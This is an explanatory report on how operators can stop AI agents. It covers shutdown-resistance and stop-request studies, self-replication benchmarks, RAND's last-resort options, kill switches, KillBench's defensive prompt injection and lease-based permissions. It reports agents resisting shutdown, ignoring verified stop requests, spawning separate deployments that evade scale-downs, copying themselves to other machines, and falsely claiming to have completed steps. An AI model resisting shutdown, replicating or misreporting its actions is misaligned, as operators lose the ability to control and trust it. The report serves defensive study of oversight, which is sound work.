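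In the hand-written scenarios, replacing permanent deletion with a restricted mode cut the share of runs in which an agent blocked the outcome from 24 to 12 percent. Suspending an agent and keeping its files might therefore meet less resistance than deleting it. But the effect varied by model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's behavior barely changed.

Critics object that such scenarios are contrived. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two earlier studies of self-preservation and finds that both relied on artificial crises and explicitly primed the model with a goal. In one, a harmful action was the only way to preserve the goal, so the model may have been solving the problem as posed, or playing a role.

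Zhang and colleagues' test avoids part of this objection, because the agent always has an acceptable option. But they identified eight pressures that might encourage resistance, and every main scenario applies at least seven of them. The 26.4 percent therefore comes from a stress test and doesn't estimate how often deployed agents resist.

### Stop requests during ordinary work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in more ordinary situations. The researchers took recordings of coding work, inserted a request to stop partway through, and observed what the model did next. They used six wordings of the request, and the models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from the operator.

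The models postponed stopping, refused to stop or carried on with the work in 0.8 percent of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 percent on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4 percent on sessions recorded from real developers. The highest rate for any model was 11.7 percent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks.

Even these low rates matter when an agent has many replicas. If ten replicas each had an independent 3.6 percent chance of ignoring a stop request, the chance that at least one kept running would be 31 percent.

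The models complied much less often when they could not verify the request. On the command-line tasks, Qwen's non-compliance rate rose to 47.5 percent, and Anthropic's Fable 5's rose from zero to 23 percent. In 77 percent of the failures without verification, the model kept working and did not refuse or ask for a delay, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed these cases.

Some models had the opposite problem and often obeyed stop requests regardless of who made them. When Biyani and colleagues hid a stop request in a file or query result that the agent read during its task, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 requests, while Qwen obeyed none. A customer might be able to halt the refund agent by writing a stop order in a message if it behaved like Gemini, but an agent that behaved like Qwen might ignore the retailer's own engineers.

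Verification didn't completely solve the problem. In the developer sessions, 60.8 percent of the failures came after the check had confirmed the request was genuine. Some models gave unfinished work as their reason for continuing. When Kimi K3 was told to stop because its token budget was nearly exhausted, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

These failures are milder than sabotage. On the two sets of benchmark tasks, Biyani and colleagues recorded the model's next response without running its commands, so they didn't test whether the model would go on to get around a stop that the operator enforced.

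### Stops that don't need the model's cooperation

An engineer can set the replica count to zero or close the payment account without the model's cooperation. The model can resist only if it acts beforehand, or if it receives information about the shutdown while it still has tools that could interfere. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest several ways to limit these opportunities.

In the hand-written scenarios, the agent had to carry out the necessary step itself, and when it resisted, it blocked the outcome 82 percent of the time. When the step was already scheduled and would go ahead unless the agent interfered, agents resisted slightly more often but blocked the outcome in fewer than half of those cases. Operators should therefore avoid shutdown procedures that rely on the agent to complete them.

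Agents resisted most often when asked to give up access or computing power, doing so in 69 percent of those runs. The retailer should revoke such permissions itself instead of telling the agent to give them up. A parent agent may also be a poor choice for shutting down its own sub-agents. In 70 percent of the runs where agents resisted shutting down a related agent, they intervened directly to prevent the shutdown.

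The agent's own report is unreliable as well. In 35 percent of all self-preservation cases, the agent promised to take the step and never did, and in another 9 percent it falsely claimed to have taken it. The engineer has to check the tool log, and sometimes the content of the agent's submission, because some agents made the expected tool call but left out important information.

### Agents that add replicas as part of their job

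An agent can also undo a stop just by doing its assigned work. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran agents on Kubernetes with instructions to keep their service continuously available, while an automated process repeatedly reduced the number of replicas.

Eighteen of the 21 model configurations tested added replicas in at least some runs. Most only raised the replica count in the original deployment, where the automated process reduced it again. Seven configurations sometimes created a separate deployment that the process didn't touch, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 70 percent of its runs without extended thinking. The models dated from 2024 to mid-2025, so current ones would probably succeed more often.

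Liu and colleagues describe the separate deployment as an escape from a threat to the agent's existence. But the agent had instructions to keep the service running, so an agent with no interest in its own survival would have done the same. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet created a working separate deployment, saw that the original was still shrinking, apparently concluded that the task was unfinished, and created another.

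An engineer reducing the replicas by hand would have looked the same to these agents as the automated process did. Restart policies have the same problem, but here a model decides how to respond and can choose something nobody configured.

Suppose the retailer lets its refund agent start extra copies when it falls behind. With 600 requests waiting, the agent creates a second deployment, "refund-catchup", with ten replicas. An engineer then notices wrong refunds and scales the original deployment to zero replicas. The agent has followed its instructions throughout, but the second deployment keeps paying ten refunds a minute and could take an hour to empty the queue.

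The permissions an agent holds over the orchestrator determine how it could interfere with a stop.

| Permission | Ordinary use | How it can defeat a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Change its own replica count | Clearing a backlog | A surviving copy can reverse a cut |
| Create new deployments or jobs | Running a task on another machine | A stop aimed at the original misses the new copies |
| Create scheduled jobs | Making a nightly check | A new copy starts after every old one has gone |
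| Edit the deployment repository | Updating its own settings | Argo CD applies the agent's change and may reverse the engineer's |
| Issue credentials | Giving a sub-agent access to a service | Revoking the agent's key leaves the others valid |

Permission to change the replica count is less dangerous than permission to create deployments, scheduled jobs or credentials, all of which can outlast the copy that created them. An agent can change the count only while a copy is running. Read-only access to the count carries none of these risks, and it may be all an agent needs to report that it is falling behind.

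The refund agent probably doesn't need permission to add replicas either, since an autoscaler can add them when the queue is long, up to a maximum that the retailer sets. If the agent does need to start jobs, it could request them from a separate program that labels each job with the agent's name and limits the total. The engineer could then find every job by its label and tell the program to refuse new ones.

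An engineer should revoke the agent's access to the orchestrator before deleting its replicas. A deleted replica may have 30 seconds to shut down, which is long enough to create another deployment.

### Copying itself to another machine

"refund-catchup" runs entirely on the retailer's own cluster, where an engineer can find and delete it. Copying itself to an outside machine is harder for the agent. It has to obtain a suitable machine, copy the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the agent program onto it, start them, and keep them running.

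*RepliBench*, a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, breaks self-replication into 86 tasks. In the first published results, five leading models could rent cloud machines, write self-spreading programs, and copy model weights out of systems with simple security. They struggled to pass the identity checks that some services require and to set up copies that kept running reliably. *SOCK* (2025), another benchmark, found that models also had trouble retaining context and making decisions across several agents.

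UK AISI argues that a model that can't do every component task probably can't replicate by itself, but that success on all of them wouldn't prove it could complete the whole process. By the third quarter of 2025, UK AISI had seen several of these component abilities improving, but only in controlled, simplified environments.

Other researchers have tested self-replication from start to finish. In an early example, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), the AI system already had access to the machine it had to copy itself to. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) instead told agents to break into another machine and install a working model and agent program there. Each target had a single, fairly easy security flaw and no further defences.

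Success rates rose quickly with newer models. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of runs, while Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81 percent. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33 percent, up from zero for GPT-5. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so it succeeded in about 15 percent of all runs.

For some models, installing the copy was harder than breaking in. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64 percent of runs, but its sub-agent found the model's files in only 26 percent, and 19 percent ended with a working copy.

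In a longer test, Air and colleagues gave one instruction to a smaller Qwen model on a machine in Canada. The model copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next one spread to India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The researchers ended the experiment there, although the last copy could have continued.

Air and colleagues measured whether agents could replicate when told to, so their results are little evidence of whether agents would do so unprompted. The targets were also unusually easy, and each machine in the chain already had a processor powerful enough to run the model. But the newest model they tested with a stated release date came out in March 2026, so the results probably understate what the best models can do now.

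In these tests, the Claude and GPT models installed a Qwen model rather than copying themselves, because their own weights stay on their developers' servers. If the refund agent copied only its program to another machine, the copy would still have to call the hosted model, and the model company could cut off its access. If the copy included an openly available model, it could run without the company, so cutting off access wouldn't stop it.

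### Copies on machines the operator doesn't control

Setting the replica count to zero doesn't stop such a copy once it is running on someone else's machine, because the orchestrator doesn't list it. The operator may have no right to log in to the machine or switch it off. The machine's owner can, but may not know the copy is there. Closing the payment account would still stop the copy's refunds, but nothing else it might do.

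Services can block a harmful agent without knowing who started it, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. But without that information, it is harder to find the remaining copies and decide who should act against them. RAND, a research organisation, asked participants in its *Infinite Potential* exercises to advise the US president on a hypothetical global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was responsible emerged as a central need because the answer would shape the international response.

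Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes containing an AI that has copied itself from eliminating it. Containment removes what the copies need to run, such as computing power or network access. But an AI working against its overseers might have left dormant copies on other devices, and these could start again when network access was restored. Responders would therefore have to remove the copies before lifting the restrictions.

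### RAND's assessment of last-resort options

The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers an extreme case in which an AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens a catastrophe. It examines three responses that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone, and concludes that none is likely to be reliable.

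The first is to detonate nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Ordinary building materials would weaken the pulse, and data centres might be especially well shielded. The attack could also knock out power and communications that people would need to keep fighting the AI, and other nuclear powers might mistake it for a first strike.

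The second response is to shut down the internet. One method is to shut down the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, nine of them based in the United States. Most name lookups would probably fail after about a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the network would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as private and satellite links. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate.

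The third option is to release other software against the rogue AI. Vermeer discusses "digital vermin", which would spread and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and a "hunter/killer" AI, which would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. He thinks these tools are more likely to work, but they remain speculative. Restrictions that kept a hunter/killer AI under human control might also make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI. Digital vermin would ideally have their own kill switch, which the rogue AI might discover and use against them.

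Vermeer recommends prevention and planning with other countries and companies before a crisis, since this would allow faster local and national responses. He excludes local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, from his assessment. These measures are more relevant to the copies in Air and colleagues' longer test, which ran on three machines rented from two cloud providers. Each provider could have switched off its machines once someone told it which ones were running the copies.

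## Kill switches that an operator triggers

A kill switch is any mechanism that lets someone outside an agent halt it. Operators have several, and some depend more than others on the agent itself. A message telling the agent to stop works only if the model reads it and obeys, and a flag works only if the agent program checks it. A payment provider can close the agent's account whatever the model or the program does.

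### Telling the model to stop

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested stop messages on agents running a routine server health check. After the agent's first or second command, a notice told it to halt, issue no more commands and report back. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two older OpenAI models, didn't stop in any of 40 runs. In half of these runs, the notice appeared in the output of the agent's own command, and no agent mentioned it. In the other half, it arrived as a message in the conversation, and every agent acknowledged it but finished the health check anyway. On the same set-up, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80 percent of runs.

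Newer models do better, at least when they can verify the request, as the coding tests by Biyani and colleagues showed. Munirathinam also tried a method that doesn't depend on the model, in which the surrounding program watched for the halt notice and ended the agent's loop. This stopped all 120 runs across six models, compared with 23 percent when the same task relied on the model to comply.

### KillBench: halting a stranger's agent through a web page

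The owner of a website that someone else's agent is attacking can't kill the agent's process or close its model account, but does control the pages the agent reads. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) introduces KillBench, a benchmark that measures how often text planted in a page makes a harmful agent stop. Planting such text is a defensive use of prompt injection, which hides instructions in content that an agent will read.

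KillBench has 550 prompts that set an agent a harmful task, such as collecting people's contact details or probing a shop's website for security holes. The prompts use ten known ways of wording a request so that a model won't refuse it. The researchers put the stop text on the second page of each run, so every agent that hadn't already refused would read it. They tested four texts:

- a direct command to halt
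- a legal notice citing computer-misuse laws
- GCG, a string of characters that an algorithm had optimised to trigger refusals in a different model
- AutoGuard, a hidden passage that an automated search had selected because it led models to judge their own task illegitimate

Some models refuse harmful tasks without any help, so the researchers exclude those runs:

conditional halt rate = share of runs halted on reading the text ÷ (1 − share refused beforehand)

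If a model refuses 40 of 100 tasks on its own and the text immediately halts another 30, the rate is 30 of the remaining 60, or 50 percent. Lee and colleagues also used GPT-5.2 to run 250 harmless tasks with the same texts in place.

| Text on the page | Average halt rate, harmful agents | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Direct command | 46.3% | 0.8% |
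| Legal notice | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| GCG | 3.7% | 48.4% |

The averages combine very different results. AutoGuard halted 98 percent of runs by an agent that used Grok 4.3 and could read images. Across all four texts, the average was 46 percent for GPT-5.2 and 9 percent for Gemma 4. An attacker can also instruct the agent to ignore stop messages in pages, which cut AutoGuard's average rate from 56.8 to 16.4 percent. A model whose users had removed its refusals still halted in 39 percent of runs with AutoGuard, but almost never with the legal notice.

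Real rates would probably be lower, because an agent may skip the page or drop the text before the model sees it. The researchers ran each combination only once, tested only web agents, and counted halts rather than harm prevented. The damage to harmless agents is a more serious problem for a site that wants their business. Lee and colleagues suggest placing the text only where most harm occurs, such as on payment pages. Blocking the agent's access, as Hugging Face did, is more dependable when the site can identify the agent.

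### Seven switches that don't ask the model

An operator who runs the agent has better options. The table starts with the one that relies most on the agent's own software.

| Switch | Trigger | What halts | How fast | What keeps running | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Someone changes a stored value | Each copy that checks it | At the next check | The action under way; copies that don't check | The team running the agent |
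| Process kill | A signal or delete command | One process | At once if forced, otherwise up to 30 seconds on Kubernetes | Other copies, remote sub-agents | The machine's or cluster's administrator |
| Block on new instances | A rule in the orchestrator or on staff computers | Future copies | At the next attempted start | Every existing copy | The platform or security team |
| Tool gateway | A switch in the gateway | Tool calls that pass through it | At the next call | Calls already forwarded; other routes | The gateway's administrator |
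| Credential revocation | An administrator cancels a key or token | Access to services that accept it | From the next request to the token's expiry | The program; its other credentials | The identity team or outside service |
| Network isolation | A firewall rule | The program's connections | Seconds, though open connections may last longer | Local work; jobs already handed to others | The network team or cloud provider |
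| Refusal by the model provider | A closed account | New model output | At the next model request | Actions the model has already chosen | The model provider |

### Flags, kills and blocks on new copies

*Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) demonstrates the flag with a few lines of code that check a value before every action. The agent must not be able to write to that value, or it could switch itself back on. The demonstration uses an environment variable, but a running program normally keeps the copy it received when it started, so a live system needs a shared store that the program rereads before each action.

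How quickly a program stops also depends on how often it checks the kill switch. A refund replica that checks before each action can stop partway through a request, before it pays, while one that checks only when it takes a new request will finish the current refund.

In Hemingway's code, a missing value lets the agent continue, so an engineer who mistyped the agent's name while setting the flag would not stop it, though Hemingway recommends failing closed, so that a missing value halts the agent. A flag can also disappear in a restart. Cohorte AI's *Kill switches* describes a monitor that can save its list of killed agents to disk and reload it at startup, after which only an explicit command revives them. On Kubernetes, the retailer would have to keep that file outside the pod, because a replacement pod may start on another machine with an empty disk.

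A stop command in an agent framework may leave a tool running. According to *Airlock*, cancelling a run in OpenAI's Agents SDK ends an asynchronous tool only when it next pauses to wait for something, and a synchronous tool keeps running. Killing the whole process ends both.

Reid and colleagues recommend that a parent agent signal its sub-agents to shut down when it does. This works only if the parent is still running and behaving properly. A forced kill gives the parent no chance to signal them, so an engineer who relies on this method should send the ordinary termination signal first. Reid and colleagues also suggest limiting how many sub-agents run at once, which would reduce the damage if the parent's signal failed.

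A block on new instances stops an orchestrator or a user from replacing what the engineer has killed. CrowdStrike, a security company, describes such a block for staff computers, where a customer defines which agents may run. Munirathinam built one for Kubernetes that can refuse a request to create a pod. It exempts the system's own accounts so that it can't stop the cluster from working. That exemption would probably let the ReplicaSet controller keep creating replacements, so the engineer would still have to set the desired number of replicas to zero. The kubelet can also restart a killed process inside an existing pod without creating a new one.

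### Gateways that refuse tool calls

A tool gateway is a program that relays an agent's tool calls to outside services. MintMCP's *Operational controls* documents a switch that rejects all such calls across a customer's organisation, starting with the next request. Human users lose their tools too. The administrator's pages and the logs stay available, so staff can investigate and turn the gateway back on. When they do, most failing programs succeed on their next attempt, so an agent stuck retrying a refund would pay it immediately.

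PolicyLayer, which sells a similar gateway, acknowledges that the gateway can't stop calls it has already forwarded. For the retailer, those would be at most ten payments, one for each replica.

Khan makes a good case for putting this control outside the agent framework. When he ran live models on unmodified frameworks, an action went ahead during an approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. He then built a gate that holds each action until someone decides on it, refuses actions from cancelled runs and blocks duplicates. It prevented every failure he had measured on six frameworks and added about a millisecond to each write.

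The result depends on every action passing through the gate. Khan enforced this for network traffic at the operating-system level, but a malicious tool might still act through shared files or other local channels.

### Why revocation can lag

Revoking a credential works even against copies that nobody has found, but it may take a while. With many services, the agent first obtains an access token, a signed digital pass with an expiry time, and sends it with each request instead of a password. The service checks the signature and the expiry time, often without contacting the issuer. When an administrator tells the issuer to cut the agent off, the issuer grants no new tokens, but services may continue to accept the old ones until they expire.

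Okta, a company that manages logins, describes this gap in its own product for AI agents. An administrator has to manually disable the agent's record, its linked application and the server that issues its tokens. Existing tokens remain valid until they expire, unless the administrator revokes them. Even then, a service that doesn't check tokens with the issuer may keep accepting them. If the retailer's tokens had 25 minutes left, ten replicas would have time to pay 250 more refunds, which is more than the 200 in the queue.

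Disabling the server may also stop other programs that get their tokens from it. If an administrator replaces a shared credential in an outside store, MintMCP may also keep using its stored copy of the old one for about five minutes. That would allow another 50 refunds if the payment provider still accepted the old credential.

Tokens that last only a few minutes shorten the wait. A gateway that checks its own records on each call avoids most of the wait, as long as the agent never holds a credential it could use elsewhere.

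Revocation can also reach sub-agents if their credentials derive from the parent's. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal and technical scheme for delegating authority to agents, in which cancelling the parent's credential invalidates every credential derived from it. The retailer could then cut off a parcel tracker without finding it first. Services that take part in the scheme would refuse a copy made outside the chain of delegation, because it would hold no derived credential, but other services might accept it.

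### Cutting the network or the model

Network isolation works even if the operator no longer knows which credentials the agent holds. Isolating one pod is usually better than isolating its whole machine, because an orchestrator may treat an isolated machine as failed and start replacements elsewhere. Fencing is meant to make sure the old copy has stopped before a replacement starts. Isolation can also stop the operator from monitoring the agent, so a route should stay open for logs.

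If the model provider closes the retailer's account, no copy of the agent can use that provider's model to make new decisions, wherever it is running. The retailer can get much the same effect by routing all its model requests through a gateway and blocking them there. A replica that has already received the reply "refund 40 dollars" can still issue the refund, and a program with a backup model may switch to it. Closing the account also stops every other agent that uses it, including any the retailer is using to investigate.

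### A full stop for the refund agent

None of these switches is enough for the refund agent, which has ten replicas, a queue of 200 requests and an unknown number of parcel trackers. The engineer has to combine them:

1. **Block new starts.** Switch off Argo CD's automatic updating, delete the autoscaler, pause the schedules and revoke the agent's permission to create jobs.
2. **Cut its power to act.** Have the payment provider refuse the agent's keys, and do the same for vouchers and email.
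3. **Stop the copies.** Set the replica count to zero, then find and terminate the parcel trackers.
4. **Drain the queued work.** Move the waiting requests to a queue that no worker reads.
5. **Preserve the records.** Copy the logs, workflow histories and agent's notes to storage the agent can't reach.
6. **Verify.** Search every region for copies and try a small payment with the old keys, which the provider should refuse.

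The engineer blocks new starts first because a replica that starts after the keys are revoked may fetch new ones. The agent keeps paying refunds during this step, so if it takes two minutes, another 20 go out. If the engineer can close the payment account in seconds and no replica can obtain another key, closing the account first makes sense. Two engineers could also take both steps at once.

If the engineer stops the copies before blocking their keys, any copy that the search misses keeps issuing refunds. Even the copies it finds may have 30 seconds to shut down, enough for about five more refunds. If the keys are blocked first, any refund a missed copy attempts will fail. The engineer also has time to save the memory of one copy, which would otherwise be lost when its process ends.

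The replicas shouldn't stay in that condition for long, because they keep taking requests from the queue. If the program deletes a request after a failed payment, ten replicas could empty the queue in 20 minutes without paying anyone. They might also tell customers that their refunds are on the way.

Draining the queue too early causes similar confusion. If the replicas are still running during a five-minute move, they take up to 50 of the requests being moved, and nobody can then be sure which customers are still waiting. The engineer also shouldn't delete anything while stopping copies or moving requests, because the records aren't safe until the fifth step. A check made before the queue and trackers are under control can be correct but out of date a minute later.

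Workato's *Stop an on-prem agent* recommends part of this order for a connector program that isn't an AI agent. The operator stops routing work to the program, then sends the termination signal and gives it 30 seconds by default to complete pending requests. That suits maintenance, where the pending requests should be completed. The refund agent's pending requests include the payments the operator is trying to stop, so the operator has to revoke its keys before sending the signal.

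TechTarget, a technology publisher, gives a shorter procedure for stopping a support agent that issues refunds outside company policy: disable the agent, revoke its tools and force its sessions into a halted state. The procedure would stop the replicas, but it doesn't mention the queue or sub-agents working elsewhere. When the retailer resumes, it should restore the payment keys last, after terminating any workflow still retrying a payment.

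### What MuleSoft and CrowdStrike sell

Two "kill switch" products launched in 2026 mainly block an agent's access to models. MuleSoft, which sells software that connects business systems, puts its switch at a model proxy, a gateway between agents and the models they call. The company's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* explains that one policy flags suspicious behaviour and another blocks the agent once a person has reviewed the evidence and confirmed the quarantine.

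MuleSoft advertises the block as covering every model proxy at once, so that alternative routes and automatic retries are useless. But according to its instructions, the block applies only at proxies where the customer has installed the policy, and only on gateways that the customer manages itself. If the retailer forgot to install it on one proxy, its agent could keep using that proxy. The policy also requires an exact match with the agent's identifier, so the retailer has to configure the same identity in both policies.

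A replica that has already received the model's decision could still pay a refund, because the documented block covers access to models but not to the retailer's payment account. Human review also adds delay. By default, MuleSoft waits an hour before repeating an alert about the same agent and the same kind of behaviour, so if the reviewer missed the first alert, the ten replicas could process 600 refunds before the second.

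MuleSoft also claims that one "Restore" command returns the agent to its exact state before the freeze, without manual data repair. That would be useful after a false alarm. But after a real fault, the restored agent could resume with the same bad notes, and the retailer's staff may have paid some customers by hand in the meantime.

CrowdStrike launched its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026. Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026) quotes the company's announcement that a defender can terminate an agent where it runs, block it from launching again and cut off its network access. According to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026), the only feature available that day was blocking model access. CrowdStrike planned to add termination on staff computers "soon", but gave no date, and was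 still developing controls for cloud systems, identities and browsers.

CrowdStrike's product page, *AI Detection and Response*, is consistent with the narrower account. It advertises the ability to quickly cut off access to designated models and providers, but lists enforcement by agent type as "coming soon". If the retailer's refund agent and stock-ordering agent used the same model, blocking that model would halt both. Two months earlier, CrowdStrike's product chief had told SiliconANGLE that the company had no kill switch in the form customers might expect.

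A Gartner analyst quoted by Slashdot called such a switch "an emergency brake, not a rewind button", because it may prevent further actions without reversing earlier ones. For the refund agent, either product could perform part of the second step in the sequence, but the retailer would still need its payment provider, orchestrator and queue to complete the stop.

### How much to stop

MuleSoft says customers can halt a single request, a session, one agent instance or everything belonging to a tenant (one customer organisation). It distinguishes a soft stop, which lets work in progress finish, from a hard stop, which ends traffic immediately.

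A narrow stop does less damage to the business, but the operator has to be able to tell agents apart. *Optional Traps* (2026) tested this by planting fake credentials as bait for a group of attacking agents. A gateway revoked the access of any agent that used one. It cut off three attackers between 39 and 59 seconds after serving the bait and denied all 58 of their later requests, while other agents kept their access. It also cut off a legitimate agent that already had the correct key but instead used a bait key that seemed to have leaked. A company that automates narrow stops should expect to halt some useful agents by mistake.

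How much the engineer should stop depends on where the fault is. If one customer's message contains instructions that mislead the agent, stopping that session may be enough, but the engineer must also remove the message from the queue, or another replica will pick it up within two minutes. If the fault is in the instructions that all ten replicas share, stopping only the one that triggered the alert leaves nine making the same mistake. When the engineer can't tell where the fault is, stopping all ten and then restarting the healthy ones is usually better than looking for the fault one replica at a time.

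### Who can press the switch, and who can reach it

A stop command needs authentication, because an outsider who can forge one can shut down the business. Perez warns that an agent may obey a stop command without checking who issued it or whether they were authorised, as some models did in the tests with hidden stop requests. It is safer for the engineer to log in to the gateway or orchestrator, which checks the engineer's permission and carries out the stop, so the model doesn't have to judge whether a command is genuine. If separate systems have to pass the command along, each should check a digital signature and a timestamp so that nobody can replay an old command.

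Restarting an agent should require a stricter check than stopping it, because a mistaken restart can resume the wrong payments, while a mistaken stop delays refunds. MintMCP uses the same toggle and permission for both. The retailer could let any engineer on duty stop the agent but require a second person to approve restarting it. It should also record who stopped or restarted the agent and when, as MintMCP's and MuleSoft's products do.

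The agent must not be able to reach the switch. Perez argues that a law requiring a stop doesn't create one, and that a stop has to rest on controls the agent can't "alter, disable, or circumvent". In practice, this means checking the agent's permissions on every system involved in the stop. For example, MintMCP's administrative tools use a different path from its gateway and keep working while the gateway is off, so an agent with access to them could still restart connectors. OpenAI's agents made themselves administrators of a package server, so they could have reached a switch on that server.

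This separation matters because a kill switch has to work when a model doesn't comply, which is rare, and when the agent program has a bug, which is more common. TechTarget justifies the separation with a broader claim, that an agent that can ignore a kill switch will do so. The evidence doesn't support that, since models in ordinary coding work complied with most verified requests.

Engineers who log in through the same identity service they are about to disable may lock themselves out halfway through the shutdown. An emergency account that doesn't depend on that service avoids this, as long as someone has tested it recently.

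### Drills

TechTarget recommends regular shutdown drills, including some in production, that measure response time, confirm that revoked credentials no longer work and check that the agent can't bypass the switch. MuleSoft advises customers to practise killing and restoring an agent that isn't in production. That is a sensible start, but a practice agent may lack the autoscaler, second region or unfinished work that makes the real one hard to stop.

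The retailer could run its drill on the live system during a quiet hour, using test customers and very small refunds. It should time each stage separately. Suppose an alert arrives at 2:00, the engineer decides to stop the agent at 2:20, the payment provider refuses the agent's keys from 2:23, and the team confirms at 2:50 that no copy is running. If there are always refunds waiting, the agent might pay 230 after the alert, 200 of them before the engineer decides to stop it. A faster switch could then prevent at most 30 refunds, while giving the night engineer clearer authority to stop the agent could prevent far more.

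The time to a verified stop in this drill is 50 minutes, although the last refund went out after 23. In a real incident, the team wouldn't know during the 27 minutes in between whether payments had ended, so it couldn't safely notify customers or begin to restart.

A useful drill also includes surprises. A colleague could start an eleventh replica in another region beforehand, or leave a parcel tracker running days after its parent closed, and see whether the team finds it. After the team reports success, the colleague could reboot a machine, commit an unrelated change to the repository and send a new request to the queue. If a refund attempt then appears in the payment provider's log, something has brought the agent back.

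## Permissions that lapse unless they are renewed

A kill switch works only if someone uses it and the command reaches the right place. A lease instead gives the agent permission to act that expires at a set time unless someone or something outside the agent renews it. To stop the agent, the operator stops renewing the lease, and the agent loses its permission when the current lease expires.

Few agent systems have permissions that lapse unless they are renewed. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory and state, found that only 72 dealt with authority. It found mechanisms for granting and checking permission, but almost none for letting it expire.

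### File servers and train drivers

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed the idea for shared files. A workstation keeps a local copy of a file and holds a lease on it for a set period, such as ten seconds. Before the server lets anyone change the file, it needs the approval of every workstation with a current lease. If a workstation doesn't answer, the server waits for the lease to expire, then goes ahead. The server never has to find out whether the workstation has crashed or only lost its connection, which is the question that makes failover difficult.

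Railways had long used the same principle in dead-man's switches. The driver has to keep pressing a pedal or button, and the train stops if the driver lets go, even when the driver has collapsed and nobody has noticed.

### How long the agent can keep acting

Suppose the retailer gives its refund agent 60-second leases, and the payment service rejects any request without a current lease. An engineer then sets the issuer, the program that grants the leases, to refuse all renewals.

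In the worst case, a replica renewed its lease just before the refusal and has the full 60 seconds left. The payment service uses its own clock to decide when the lease has expired. If that clock is up to one second behind the issuer's, the service could accept a new request 61 seconds after the refusal. If the request then takes up to 300 seconds to complete, the last effect comes after 361 seconds:

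longest activity after refusal = remaining lease time + clock error + longest in-flight action = 60 + 1 + 300 = 361 seconds

Clock error is dangerous only when the payment service's clock is behind the issuer's, because the service then accepts the lease after it should have expired. If the service's clock is ahead, the lease just ends early. Gray and Cheriton made the same distinction for file servers.

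Most of the 361 seconds comes from the in-flight action, so shortening the lease has a limited effect. Cutting the lease to ten seconds reduces the total to 311 seconds. Keeping the 60-second lease but splitting long payment jobs into 30-second steps, each of which needs a current lease, reduces it to 91 seconds. If the service accepts a payment at 6 p.m. and schedules it for midnight, the payment counts as a six-hour in-flight action unless the service checks the lease again before paying.

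### Copies that nobody has found

The same limit applies to a replica that a forced deletion removed from the orchestrator's list, one on a machine that has lost contact with the cluster, and a parcel tracker whose parent closed days ago. Each needs a current lease to make a payment, and the issuer will not grant one. The engineer has to refuse leases to the agent as a whole, because if only the ten replicas on the list are refused, an eleventh could keep renewing.

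Gray and Cheriton used this property for system files that every workstation shared. The server renewed all the leases with a regular broadcast. To change a file, the server left it out of the next broadcast and waited for its leases to expire. It did not have to contact the leaseholders or keep a list of them.

A time limit on an agent holds only if the services it calls enforce it. Reid and colleagues recommend giving agents a maximum lifespan so that orphaned ones shut down automatically. This helps with ordinary orphans, but if the agent program enforces its own limit, a bug can disable that limit. Even a correct program might check its lease, freeze for two minutes because its machine is overloaded, and then send a payment after the lease has expired. The payment service therefore has to check the lease when the request arrives.

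Even then, an agent may have used its token to create a second one, which is one way Zhu and Wang say authority can outlast a credential. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) guards against this by requiring any credential obtained under a lease to expire no later than the lease. If the payment provider can't check the retailer's leases, a tool gateway that holds the real payment key can check them instead.

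*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes a way for services to make this check without contacting an issuer. A parent agent signs a short message, called a heartbeat, every ten seconds, and its sub-agents must attach a recent one to each request. The service needs only the parent's public key and a clock. After the heartbeats stop, sub-agents can authenticate for at most 40 seconds, compared with up to an hour for a common kind of access token. In one test, stopping the heartbeats cut off 49 agents across four levels of delegation within the predicted time. The limit covers only when requests are accepted, so a 300-second action accepted at the last moment could keep running until 340 seconds after the heartbeats stop.

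The parcel tracker would need a different source of heartbeats, because it outlives the refund workflow that started it.

### What an issuer outage costs

A service that receives a request without a current lease can't distinguish a refused renewal from an issuer failure. It has to reject the request in both cases, so if the issuer is down for longer than the lease lasts, every healthy agent that depends on it stops.

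A longer lease reduces how often these false stops happen but delays real ones. The table assumes that ten replicas each pay one refund a minute, that the clock error is one second, and that an accepted payment can take 300 seconds. Each replica tries to renew when a third of its lease has passed, so it always has at least two thirds left when an outage begins.

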